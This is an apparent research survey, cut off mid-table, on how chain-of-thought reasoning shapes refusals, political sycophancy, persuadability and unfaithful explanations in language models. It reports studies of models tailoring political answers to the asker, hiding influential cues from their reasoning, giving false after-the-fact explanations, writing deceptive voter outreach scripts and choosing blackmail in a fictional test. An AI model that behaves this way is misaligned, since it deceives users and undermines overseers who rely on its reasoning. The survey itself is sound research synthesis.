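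A model that answers directly has to start helping or refusing with its first words, but one that reasons first can decide anywhere in its chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for where four open models make this decision, using 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, such as one for instructions on identity theft.

For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five final replies from each chain. A separate grader read only the request and the reply, and scored the reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and detailed help. The researchers compared two quantities for each request:

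- the standard deviation of all 25 scores
- the standard deviation of the five scores from a single chain, averaged over the five chains

Suppose a request produces two chains of reasoning, and every reply from one is a refusal while every reply from the other is full help. The standard deviation of the scores is 0 within each chain but 0.5 across all replies, so the chain accounts for the whole difference. If the outcome were already settled before the reasoning began, the two standard deviations would be nearly the same.

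Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models. The standard deviation would drop by roughly a tenth even if the chain had no influence, because it tends to be lower for five scores than for 25. But for some requests in each model, it fell from about 0.5 to almost 0, far more than sampling can explain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so the same chain nearly always led to the same outcome. That model refused most of the requests, which also keeps the standard deviation low.

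The researchers then took 32 requests on which the chain clearly mattered, cut each chain off after successive sentences and had the model continue from each cut ten times. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. When the chain began with a version of "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied almost every time, with an average score of 0.98. When it instead attributed the request to another person, with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average was 0.00.

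These openings had similar effects in a Qwen model that had also learned from R1's outputs, but a third opening, about how to "educate someone", scored 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model. GPT-OSS-20B reached its decisions more gradually, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to recall and apply safety rules while reasoning. The study did not vary the training, so it can't confirm this explanation.

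Whether a model refuses a political question might also depend on how the chain of thought begins. A chain that starts with "The user wants my opinion on abortion" could lead toward declining, and one that starts with "I need to lay out the abortion debate" could lead toward a summary of both sides. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test political questions, and a company may train a model to handle requests for opinions quite differently from requests for help with crime. Their results show that different chains can lead to different outcomes, but they did not run the same models with thinking off, so the results don't show whether having a chain raises or lowers the overall refusal rate.

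A model can also flag a problem with a request in its reasoning without changing its reply. In an election test of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic asked for voter outreach scripts that would appear to come from local community members. The model wrote in its reasoning that this could be deceptive, then produced the scripts anyway. A researcher checking the chain of thought for caution would have found it, but the model did not refuse. This is a single case, and Anthropic reports that its system prompt reduced the behavior.

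### Refusals and official positions in Chinese models

Chinese models are useful for testing political refusals because their answers on some subjects follow the Chinese government's position. Lim and Röttger asked two Chinese and two American models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, half concerning China and half the United States. Each model received 36,000 requests, covering every combination of issue, 100 writing tasks, three framings and two languages. The researchers checked a Gemini model against human labels, then used it to label the replies.

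The table shows the percentage of replies with each label on issues that concern China. The "hedged" column combines mostly positive and mostly negative replies.

| Model and language | Only positive | Hedged | Neutral | Only negative | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 10.9 | 28.3 | 49.4 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | 30.2 | 19.0 | 43.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-3, English | 6.3 | 26.9 | 58.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
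| Qwen-3, Chinese | 29.5 | 18.4 | 44.9 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 6.0 | 26.7 | 54.0 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 22.1 | 22.2 | 49.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3, English | 7.0 | 24.4 | 46.9 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3, Chinese | 16.7 | 23.1 | 43.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 |

The Chinese models refused clearly more often in Chinese than in English, while the American models' refusal rates differed by half a percentage point or less. But refusals account for only a small part of the shift toward Beijing's view. When DeepSeek-V3 answered in Chinese, refusals rose by about three percentage points, while wholly positive replies rose by 19 points and hedged replies fell by nine.

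The gap between Chinese and American models was clearest on sensitive subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and censorship. The developer's country doesn't explain all of the gap, since GPT-4o-mini also became much more positive about China when it wrote in Chinese.

Lim and Röttger did not compare thinking on with thinking off, so their results don't show whether reasoning changes any of this. While reasoning, a model might recall a rule about a forbidden subject and refuse, or it might recall facts and arguments that a short answer would leave out. Qwen-3 would suit a test of this because its thinking can be turned on or off. Running the same requests in both languages and both modes, with the six labels kept separate, would show whether thinking replaces refusals with neutral summaries, the official position or criticism.

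Using a downloaded copy of the model would prevent the company's changes from affecting the comparison. Lim and Röttger note that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later began refusing them.

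## Whether reasoning makes positions easier to move

The evidence conflicts. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel told six models that the person asking was a conservative Republican. All six moved right, and on the main measure the two reasoning models moved furthest. But in most experiments that tested the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning made the model harder to move. Those experiments did not vary the asker's politics, and Törnberg and Schimmel did not turn reasoning on and off, so neither shows whether reasoning makes a political answer depend more on who asks.

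Reasoning could make a model's positions either easier or harder to move. Suppose a person mentions being a conservative Republican and then asks whether taxes on high incomes should rise. A model that reasons in writing could recognize that the person's party has no bearing on the merits of the tax and answer as it would for anyone else. It could also use the extra text to work out which answer a conservative would like and argue for it. That would be sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the person asking appears to believe or want.

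### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel first gave the models the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's typology quiz and 1,540 Pew survey items, with no information about the asker. They then repeated the test, the quiz and the 500 survey items that most divide Democrats and Republicans, under six conditions. In the two main conditions, the prompt opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". The questions and answer options stayed the same throughout. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

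For each survey item, the researchers measured how far the model's answer was from the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps between the model's answer and the group's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps. Suppose Democrats split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% over four ordered options, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A model that picks the first option is 0.23 from the Democrats and 0.67 from the Republicans. If it picks the third option instead, the distances are 0.50 and 0.27, so the item counts as closer to Republicans.

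When the models had no information about the asker, they were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 items. That share fell to between 14% and 43% for a conservative asker and rose to between 85% and 93% for a progressive asker. It fell furthest, to 14% or 15%, for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which the researchers class as reasoning models. The table gives the average change in each model's distance from Democrats over four runs. A positive number means the model moved away from them.

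| Model | Conservative asker | Progressive asker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.229 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5 | +0.228 | +0.008 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.146 | −0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.114 | −0.015 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.099 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o | +0.086 | −0.001 |

The gap between the top two models and the rest is large, but it's weak evidence about reasoning. If reasoning made no difference, a given pair of the six models would still take the top two places one time in 15. The order also changes on the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The conservative sentence moved DeepSeek-R1 by about 2.0 points on that test, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.8 and GPT-5 by 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can also reason before they answer, but the researchers do not report whether these models did so here.

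GPT-5 and GPT-4o also differ in training. *Framing the Narrative* cites earlier findings that larger models and models with more training on instructions can be more sycophantic on subjective questions, and that training on human preferences can make sycophancy worse. The two models could differ in any of these three factors: size, instruction training or preference training.

### Why the conservative label had the larger effect

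By the researchers' main estimate, the models moved about eight times as far toward Republicans for a conservative asker (0.081) as toward Democrats for a progressive one (0.010). This is partly because the models already leaned left and had little room to move further. In the four-option example above, even the most Democratic answer is 0.23 from the Democrats, because a single answer can't match a group that is split. The two effects are closer in size when measured by shares of items. Using the middle of each range, the progressive sentence moved the share a bit more than halfway to 100%, and the conservative sentence moved it a bit more than halfway to zero.

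Another possibility is that training has taught models to resist conservative content. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this because the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). They reason that if a left lean were a fixed commitment, the most left-leaning models should have moved least. But the same pattern would appear if the conservative sentence brought every model to the same final position, because the models that started furthest left would have further to go. The correlation is also based on only six models.

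The models may also have read the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The researchers accept that this "almost certainly contributes" but doubt that it explains everything. Their best evidence is a milder condition that described the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This condition included no request for a conservative's view, yet the answers still shifted in the same direction, though by less. A reasoning model might be especially likely to pick up an implied instruction, which would make it look more sycophantic in this test even if it had no greater tendency to please.

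The researchers suggest that the default prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models to describe who was asking, 94% of 353 descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. On the 30 most partisan items, they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time with the default prompt, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

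The models' default left lean doesn't seem to depend on their assuming that the asker is an academic. The answers they named may simply have been the ones they were going to give anyway. When the researchers had them rate the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly neutral. Describing the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the average distance from Democrats on the 30 items by less than 0.04, while the conservative sentence moved it by 0.47.

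### The same model with and without reasoning

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. They first recorded each model's answer to a neutral prompt. They then added a hint in favor of a different answer, either from the user ("I think the answer might be…") or from "a Stanford professor", and counted how often the model gave the suggested answer. About half of the questions had correct answers, and the rest were subjective, including 1,020 from a survey of social attitudes.

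Reasoning reduced sycophancy in most cases, on both factual and subjective questions. On factual questions that the model had first answered correctly, a user's hint misled Qwen 2.5 7B 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. The rate also fell in four other models, but it rose from 8% to 17% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models followed hints more often on subjective questions, and they followed the professor's hints more often than the user's. In some cases, a model followed the hint only when it reasoned. On subjective questions, its reasoning in these cases typically argued one side and left out the trade-offs.

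These results support both expectations, though the first more often. However, the models are old, and most of them reasoned only when prompted to. The hints also included an explicit answer, whereas a model given a political label has to infer what the person wants, and reasoning might help it do that.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction for trained reasoning. They had models try to persuade one another, and three of the models had a thinking mode. When a model had first answered a factual question correctly, turning its thinking on reduced how often another model talked it out of that answer, by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its message and by 10.4 points when it also sent its chain of thought. In ordinary models, a prompt to think step by step helped only slightly.

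Models' resistance to wrong answers in a factual quiz may not carry over to politics, where there is no correct answer to recover by reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 debatable claims and found them easier to persuade on these than on the factual questions. But when a model started out for or against a claim, the persuader's goal was to make it neutral, so successful persuasion usually meant a more moderate answer, not a change of sides.

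Longer answers aren't necessarily firmer. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models with counterarguments and found that those whose first answers were longer or less certain were more likely to change them. This is a correlation, and harder questions could cause both the long answers and the changes.

### Arguments on political questions

In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) added a supporting or opposing argument to each statement of the Political Compass Test. She tested DeepSeek-R1 and three ordinary models, with ten runs per setting, and scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average score when the argument came with the question.

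| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | +0.39 | −1.04 | 1.43 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | +0.79 | −0.58 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.39 | +0.35 | −0.53 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | +0.57 | +0.07 | 0.50 |

DeepSeek-R1 was neither the easiest nor the hardest model to move. Opposing arguments lowered its agreement by almost a full point, while supporting arguments had no clear effect on its average. Kaur also tested giving the model arguments after its first answer, but she reports the same averages and variances for DeepSeek-R1 in both settings. The shift sizes she reports do differ, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.

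Her study does not isolate the effect of reasoning. All four models had to explain their opinions, but the required format put the opinion first, so only DeepSeek-R1 could reason before giving one. The models also differ in size, maker and training.

In *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), nine models read human-written arguments about contested issues in American society. The full set has 107 issues, but four of the models saw only the ten on which the other five disagreed most. The prompts were neutral and gave no information about the asker. Some contained arguments for only one side, some had three for one side and one for the other, and some had equal numbers for each side.

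The models often sided with whichever position had more arguments in the prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether historic statues should come down, its answers were evenly split if the prompt contained no arguments. It answered yes every time when given only arguments in favor, and no 97% of the time when given only arguments against. A single argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act negatively when given only arguments against the law, but did so only 7% of the time when one argument in favor was added. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83% of its answers when given no arguments, but never did so when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones.

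Triedman and Shmatikov combine such changes into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. On the ten most disputed issues, scores ranged from 5.7 for Grok 3 mini to 10.6 for Grok 3. These scores look low because reversals caused by balanced arguments get the most weight. A model that always sided with the majority of the arguments, and otherwise kept its first view, would score only 33. The researchers do not separate reasoning models from others or compare reasoning settings, so the ranking provides little evidence about whether reasoning makes a model more open to arguments.

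### A label and an opinion can have opposite effects

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a user's political identity and opinion separately and together. They gave 13 models short news items based on 450 political dilemmas and asked for comments, adding a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

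All 13 models moved toward the politics of the user's group when they saw only a description of the user. The gap between right-wing and left-wing groups was 15.8 points in Kimi-K2.5 and 4.6 in Llama 3.3 70B. When the user stated an opinion, Llama moved toward it, with a gap of 10.3 points, and Kimi moved away from it, with a gap of −5.2. Across the 13 models, sensitivity to descriptions and sensitivity to stated opinions had a correlation of −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's strong response to descriptions.

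Fu and colleagues set reasoning to its lowest level wherever they could, so they did not compare reasoning levels, but their token counts suggest that some models reasoned anyway. The prompt limited comments to 200 words, and Llama used about 240 tokens per reply, while Kimi-K2.5 used about 1,000 and GLM-4.7 about 1,100. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 were also among the models most sensitive to labels, which is consistent with the large shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Reasoning may help a model infer what a group would want to hear, but Qwen3-32B was also more sensitive to labels than to opinions, and it used only about 270 tokens per reply.

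In debates, models also accommodate some users more than others. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 5,376 debates from Debate.org and ran controlled five-turn conversations. They tested two Qwen3 models, a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3 model, and recorded how often each accepted the user's argument.

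In one set of conversations, users with different politics defended the same position. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it gives the state too much power. The models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. This preference remained when two opposing users took part in the same conversation, so the models weren't just agreeing with whoever spoke last. Acceptance rose over the five turns for both progressive and conservative positions.

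The two Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, but Elbouanani and colleagues neither state whether it was on nor compare results with it on and off. Their results need not conflict with those of Törnberg and Schimmel, because a model can shift its survey answers to the right for a conservative and still reject most of the arguments a conservative makes.

### Separating a justified update from accommodation

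A change of position is not always a fault. If someone presents a good argument, a model that never moves is as badly calibrated as one that always gives in. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work by Atwell and colleagues that defined sycophancy as updating further toward a user's beliefs than Bayesian reasoning allows. For a factual claim H and new evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

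odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a higher minimum wage reduced employment in a certain city. If a study's result is three times as likely when this claim is true as when it is false, the probability should rise to 75%. The asker is about equally likely to belong to a given party whether the claim is true or false, so learning the asker's party should not change the probability. An expert's opinion can be evidence, so deferring to a professor on a mathematics problem is not always sycophancy.

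Whether the minimum wage should rise is partly a question of values, so the formula can't determine how far an answer should move. A weaker rule still applies, which is that the same argument should have the same effect whoever presents it. Testing this requires prompts that vary the person and the argument separately.

Existing studies partly separate the influence of the user from that of the arguments. Törnberg and Schimmel vary the user but supply no argument, so any shift is either accommodation or a misread instruction. *MILLSTONE* varies the arguments without describing the user. Fu and colleagues vary both, but they present opinions as emotional first-person accounts, so a model may be responding to the evidence or to the user's feelings. Elbouanani and colleagues hold the position fixed but let the arguments differ with the user's politics, so their 13.6-point gap could come from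 a preference for left-wing reasons rather than for left-wing users. *Who Flips?* varies the stated source of a counterargument, which is closer to what a political test would need.

A full test would give one model the same arguments from a conservative, a progressive and an unidentified asker, with thinking on and off. If s is the average answer, with higher values further right, two differences matter:

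- accommodation = s(conservative asker) − s(progressive asker), with the argument held fixed
- argument effect = s(right-wing argument) − s(left-wing argument), with the asker held fixed

If reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant cues, accommodation should shrink while the argument effect remains. If reasoning helps the model tailor its answers to the asker, accommodation should grow. If reasoning only makes the model harder to move, both should shrink. Most of the evidence that reasoning increases resistance comes from factual questions on which the persuader was wrong, so the resistance could reflect either better judgment or a general tendency not to change positions.

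The test should also include bad arguments of the same length as the good ones. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a persuader succeeded 46% of the time with its message alone and 66% when it added its chain of thought. Replacing that chain with meaningless filler still produced a 62% success rate, and repeating the conclusion produced 71%. A model that changes its position this much because of filler is not responding to the quality of the argument. Zhao and colleagues also reduced persuasion by telling models to look for unsupported claims, but they warn that this can prevent useful changes of position too.

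## How written reasoning can change the answer that follows it

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each answer is an average over all the reasoning texts it could have written:

p(answer | question) = sum over z of p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

Here z is one reasoning text, weighted by the chance that the model writes it.

Written reasoning can strongly influence a model's individual answers without changing its average answer. Suppose a model is asked whether the government should raise the minimum wage. In half of its responses, the reasoning focuses on low incomes, and the model then agrees 95% of the time. In the other half, the reasoning focuses on job losses, and the model then agrees 25% of the time. Overall, it agrees 60% of the time (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 25%). If it also agrees 60% of the time when it answers without reasoning first, a study that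 compares only the two averages will find no effect.

Asking the question again wouldn't reveal this influence either, because two runs with separate reasoning give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), as do two direct answers. Two answers that follow the same reasoning text agree 76.5% of the time on average, so a researcher has to generate more than one answer from the same text to detect the influence.

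Average agreement shifts when the mix of texts favors one side. If 70% of the texts focused on low incomes, agreement would rise to 74%. Explaining why reasoning moves a model left or right therefore requires explaining why the model writes some arguments more often than others, or why some arguments affect its answer more.

### Four possible mechanisms

A quick answer may leave out considerations that written reasoning brings up. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single consideration can matter. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, restarted its reasoning from each sentence, and recorded how the chance of a "yes" changed. Sentences that called a candidate's earlier job more senior made rejection much more likely. Mentioning something unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered the candidate's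 chances too.

The political evidence for this mechanism is weaker. *PoliticsBench* attributes some models' moves away from neutrality to the "Thinking" part of their role-play replies. One model began as neutral, then wrote, "So what weighs more for me?" However, the scenarios also pressed the models to take a stance, which could have had the same effect.

Reasoning may instead justify a stance that the model favored from the start. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict the final answers of five small models from their internal activity just before the models began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored at least 0.99 for every model on questions about whether a social behavior is acceptable. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning generally helped more.

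Political questions resemble the social judgments more than the puzzles, because they leave less to work out step by step. But many of the social questions were probably clear-cut, since the models got 79% to 90% of them right without reasoning. A model's stance on a contested policy may be less settled before it writes out its reasoning.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity toward the opposite answer during the reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and some models then invented facts to support the new one. For example, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, according to a finding by Boppana and colleagues cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

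Training also gives models norms for contested topics, such as presenting both sides, and these norms may appear in a model's reasoning. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a user asks GPT-OSS-120B what to say at a county meeting about resettling Afghan refugees. The user didn't state a side, but the model had access to earlier messages that were sympathetic to refugees. Its reasoning included the line "We should be balanced," but its answer was a one-sided case for accepting the refugees, ending with a call to vote yes. The transcript shows that a model's answer can depart from a norm stated in its reasoning, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

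Finally, a model may start with one argument by chance and build on it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that even small errors in the first step of a model's reasoning can sharply reduce the accuracy of its final answer. The first argument might have more influence on political questions, because later steps are less likely to expose a bad start than they are on factual problems, but the study did not test this.

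These mechanisms can operate together, but each predicts a different pattern on its own.

| Mechanism | Direction | Hedging | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding skipped considerations | toward the side that the quick answer neglected | more, if the considerations support both sides | higher if the same ones come up each time, lower if they vary |
| Justifying a favored stance | same side as the direct answer | less | little change between runs |
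| Recalling a norm of balance | toward neutral | more | higher, if the model recalls the norm each time |
| Amplifying a chance opening | no shift on average | less within each answer | lower between runs |

Questionnaire scores alone are rarely enough to identify the mechanism. For example, the small fall in repeat reliability that Kour and colleagues found could come from random differences in how the reasoning begins or from considerations that vary between runs. A stance the model favors before it starts writing is a poor explanation, because the model's internal state at that point is essentially the same on every run of the same prompt.

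### Tests that change the reasoning text

Researchers can separate the mechanisms by sampling many final answers from each of several fixed reasoning texts. If the model is only justifying a stance it already favored, different texts should lead to much the same answers. If the answer depends on how the reasoning happens to begin, answers should vary little within each text and widely between texts, as refusals did in the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues.

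Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave one model's written reasoning to another. They tested seven reasoning-trained models on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions on which people often disagree. In one set of questions, the source of the reasoning explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the model that read the reasoning explained 83% of the variation in how closely the probabilities it gave the options matched the distribution of 100 people's answers.

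If this also holds for political questions, two models given the same argument would tend to pick the same option but differ in how much probability they assigned to the other options. A study that recorded only the chosen option would miss that difference.

Reasoning texts often end by stating their answer, which can make their arguments look more influential than they are. When Chen and colleagues cut the texts into ten parts, the first five parts explained 4% of the variation in accuracy, the first nine explained 65%, and all ten explained over 99%. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a model given a finished text tends to repeat the stated answer instead of following the steps again. A political version of the test should therefore remove the conclusion from the text before the model answers.

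Stopping the reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer at once also helps to show when the answer becomes fixed. If the stance was fixed before the reasoning began, the answers should hardly change from the first sentence to the last. They should jump early if the stance depends on a chance opening, and shift gradually if it depends on considerations that accumulate. *The Last Word Often Wins* found a gradual build-up on the tasks it studied, and the final answer was rarely available early on.

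Macar and colleagues gave a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs 40 factual questions, each with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each question, they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added longer and longer portions of that text to a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from each one 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

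The rise comes partly from how the researchers chose the texts, since any text that ends in a given answer will tend to lead another run to the same answer. Texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would have been a useful control. The full set of texts gives better evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, because the word "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

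Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most specific test, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, by inserting a single consideration into a model's reasoning. They asked three reasoning-trained models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item, such as Einstein, that normally appeared in over 99% of answers. They then added a reason to leave that item out to the model's reasoning. When the reason was plausible, for example that propagandists had exploited Einstein's name, the item still appeared in 44% of answers from DeepSeek-R1, 14% from Qwen3-8B and 7% from Qwen3-235B.

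These effects are large, but each inserted passage also contained a decision, such as "I should avoid Einstein". The experiment shows that models tend to follow a decision written into their reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of arguments that leave the decision open, which are more common in political reasoning.

Editing a model's reasoning can also understate how much a consideration influences its answer. Macar and colleagues tried to deter models from blackmail in a fictional office scenario by adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern to their reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect. Models often ignored or soon overrode them, probably because the sentences didn't fit the surrounding text. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate candidate sentences at the same point and chose one with the intended meaning.

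Removing a sentence is difficult for a similar reason, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared, then measured how the outcome changed. Statements about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, so a reason that sounds decisive may have little effect on the outcome.

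To apply this method to a statement about the minimum wage, researchers would remove every mention of job losses from reasoning that ends in disagreement. If the model then agrees more often, the point about job losses affected its answer. If it raises another objection and disagrees as often as before, the reasoning was probably a justification for an answer the model was already likely to give.

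### What the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, even when that reasoning affects the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a common test for this in 2023. A researcher adds a cue to the prompt that favors one answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue when its answer changes. Older models such as GPT-3.5 typically gave other reasons and didn't mention the cue.

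Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning-trained models more often acknowledged what had influenced their answers. When a Stanford professor's supposed opinion changed an answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. With the six other cues, R1's rate ranged from 0% to 34%. All the questions were factual. Both models wrote out their reasoning, so the gap reflects differences in training rather than whether the models reasoned.

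Chua and Evans suggest that rewarding models for pleasing replies may make them less likely to disclose a cue. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses as a reward model might, and it gave the higher score to the response that did not disclose the cue in 63% to 71% of the pairs that were not ties. Disclosure may also depend on whether the cue helps. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

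Gema and colleagues included political cues in this kind of test. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material retrieved by a tool. The five kinds of preference included political leaning (liberal or conservative), ethical outlook and expertise. Another model judged whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user.

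All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from emails or notes than when they read a summary of it. A chatbot with access to a person's messages could therefore tailor its political answers and rarely mention doing so in its reasoning. The published rates combine all five kinds of preference, so the rate for political answers could differ from the average.

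Across the four ways of presenting the information, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's preference. Every scenario had a version for each side, so a model that always took a side but ignored the user would match that preference about half the time. These rates therefore don't show how much the information changed the answers.

In the two GPT-OSS models, higher reasoning effort made stated decisions to tailor the answer more common but hardly changed how often answers matched the preference. The increase may simply reflect longer reasoning, which gave the judge more text in which to find such a statement. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no comparable increase at higher effort, although their settings changed the length of the reasoning less.

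Some influences on a model's answer rarely appear in its written reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

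The hiring experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests how such an influence can work. They compared the reasoning models wrote about the same résumé under a name typical of a Black woman and under one typical of a white man. Models virtually never mention race or gender as a reason, but differences in which ordinary-looking sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. A user's party label could similarly change which arguments a model writes about taxes without appearing in any of them.

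Models do not reliably disclose their written reasoning when asked afterwards to explain an answer. Hao and colleagues asked the models why the expected item was missing from each list. When the inserted reason was plausible, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 14% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-235B 71%. When the reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to between 1% and 18%, and the models usually gave a more respectable explanation. Of the disclosure experiments described here, only the one by Gema and colleagues included political preferences.

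### Rewards can set the direction

The sum over reasoning texts favors neither the left nor the right, but training determines which texts a model tends to write. Berdoz and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to reason toward a chosen person's politics. They used group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek-AI used for R1. For each survey question, the model writes eight attempts, each with a short reasoning text and a final choice, and a program assigns each attempt a reward. As in R1's training, an attempt's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average, and training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

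The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + 1 × match

The format score is the number of correctly placed markers around the reasoning and the answer, up to four. The length score is zero if the reasoning has the target number of tokens, and falls by one for every token above or below it. The match score is 1 if the choice equals the person's recorded answer and 0 otherwise. Missing the target by 50 tokens lowers the reward half as much as giving the wrong answer. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is true or supports the choice.

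Suppose three of the eight attempts oppose a tax increase and five support it, and all eight get the same format and length scores. If the person opposed the increase, each opposing attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each supporting attempt gets −0.77. If the person supported it, both signs reverse. Training on the same eight attempts can therefore move the model toward opposing the increase or toward supporting it, depending only on whose answer the reward uses.

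The method can reinforce a position only if the model sometimes reaches it. If a model gives an answer 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of its eight attempts will give it, in which case the match score can't reinforce that position. This may be one reason it helped to begin with supervised training, in which the model copies example arguments and answers.

Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each person or party. The prompt gave only a nationality, so each model had to learn its subject's politics from the recorded answers.

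| Source | Whose answers | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartvote | 18 Swiss candidates | 48 | 12 |
| Wahl-O-Mat | 6 German parties | 646 to 760 per party | 30 from a 2024 European questionnaire |
| American National Election Studies | 21 American respondents | 67 | 12 |

The next table gives the F1 score on the test questions, averaged over the answer options. F1 combines how often a predicted answer is right with the share of true cases the model finds. Random guessing scores 50 on Smartvote, which has two options here, and 33 on the other tests, which have three. "Examples only" means the model saw some of the person's other answers in the prompt and received no training.

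| Model and test | Examples only | Supervised | Reward only | Supervised, then reward |
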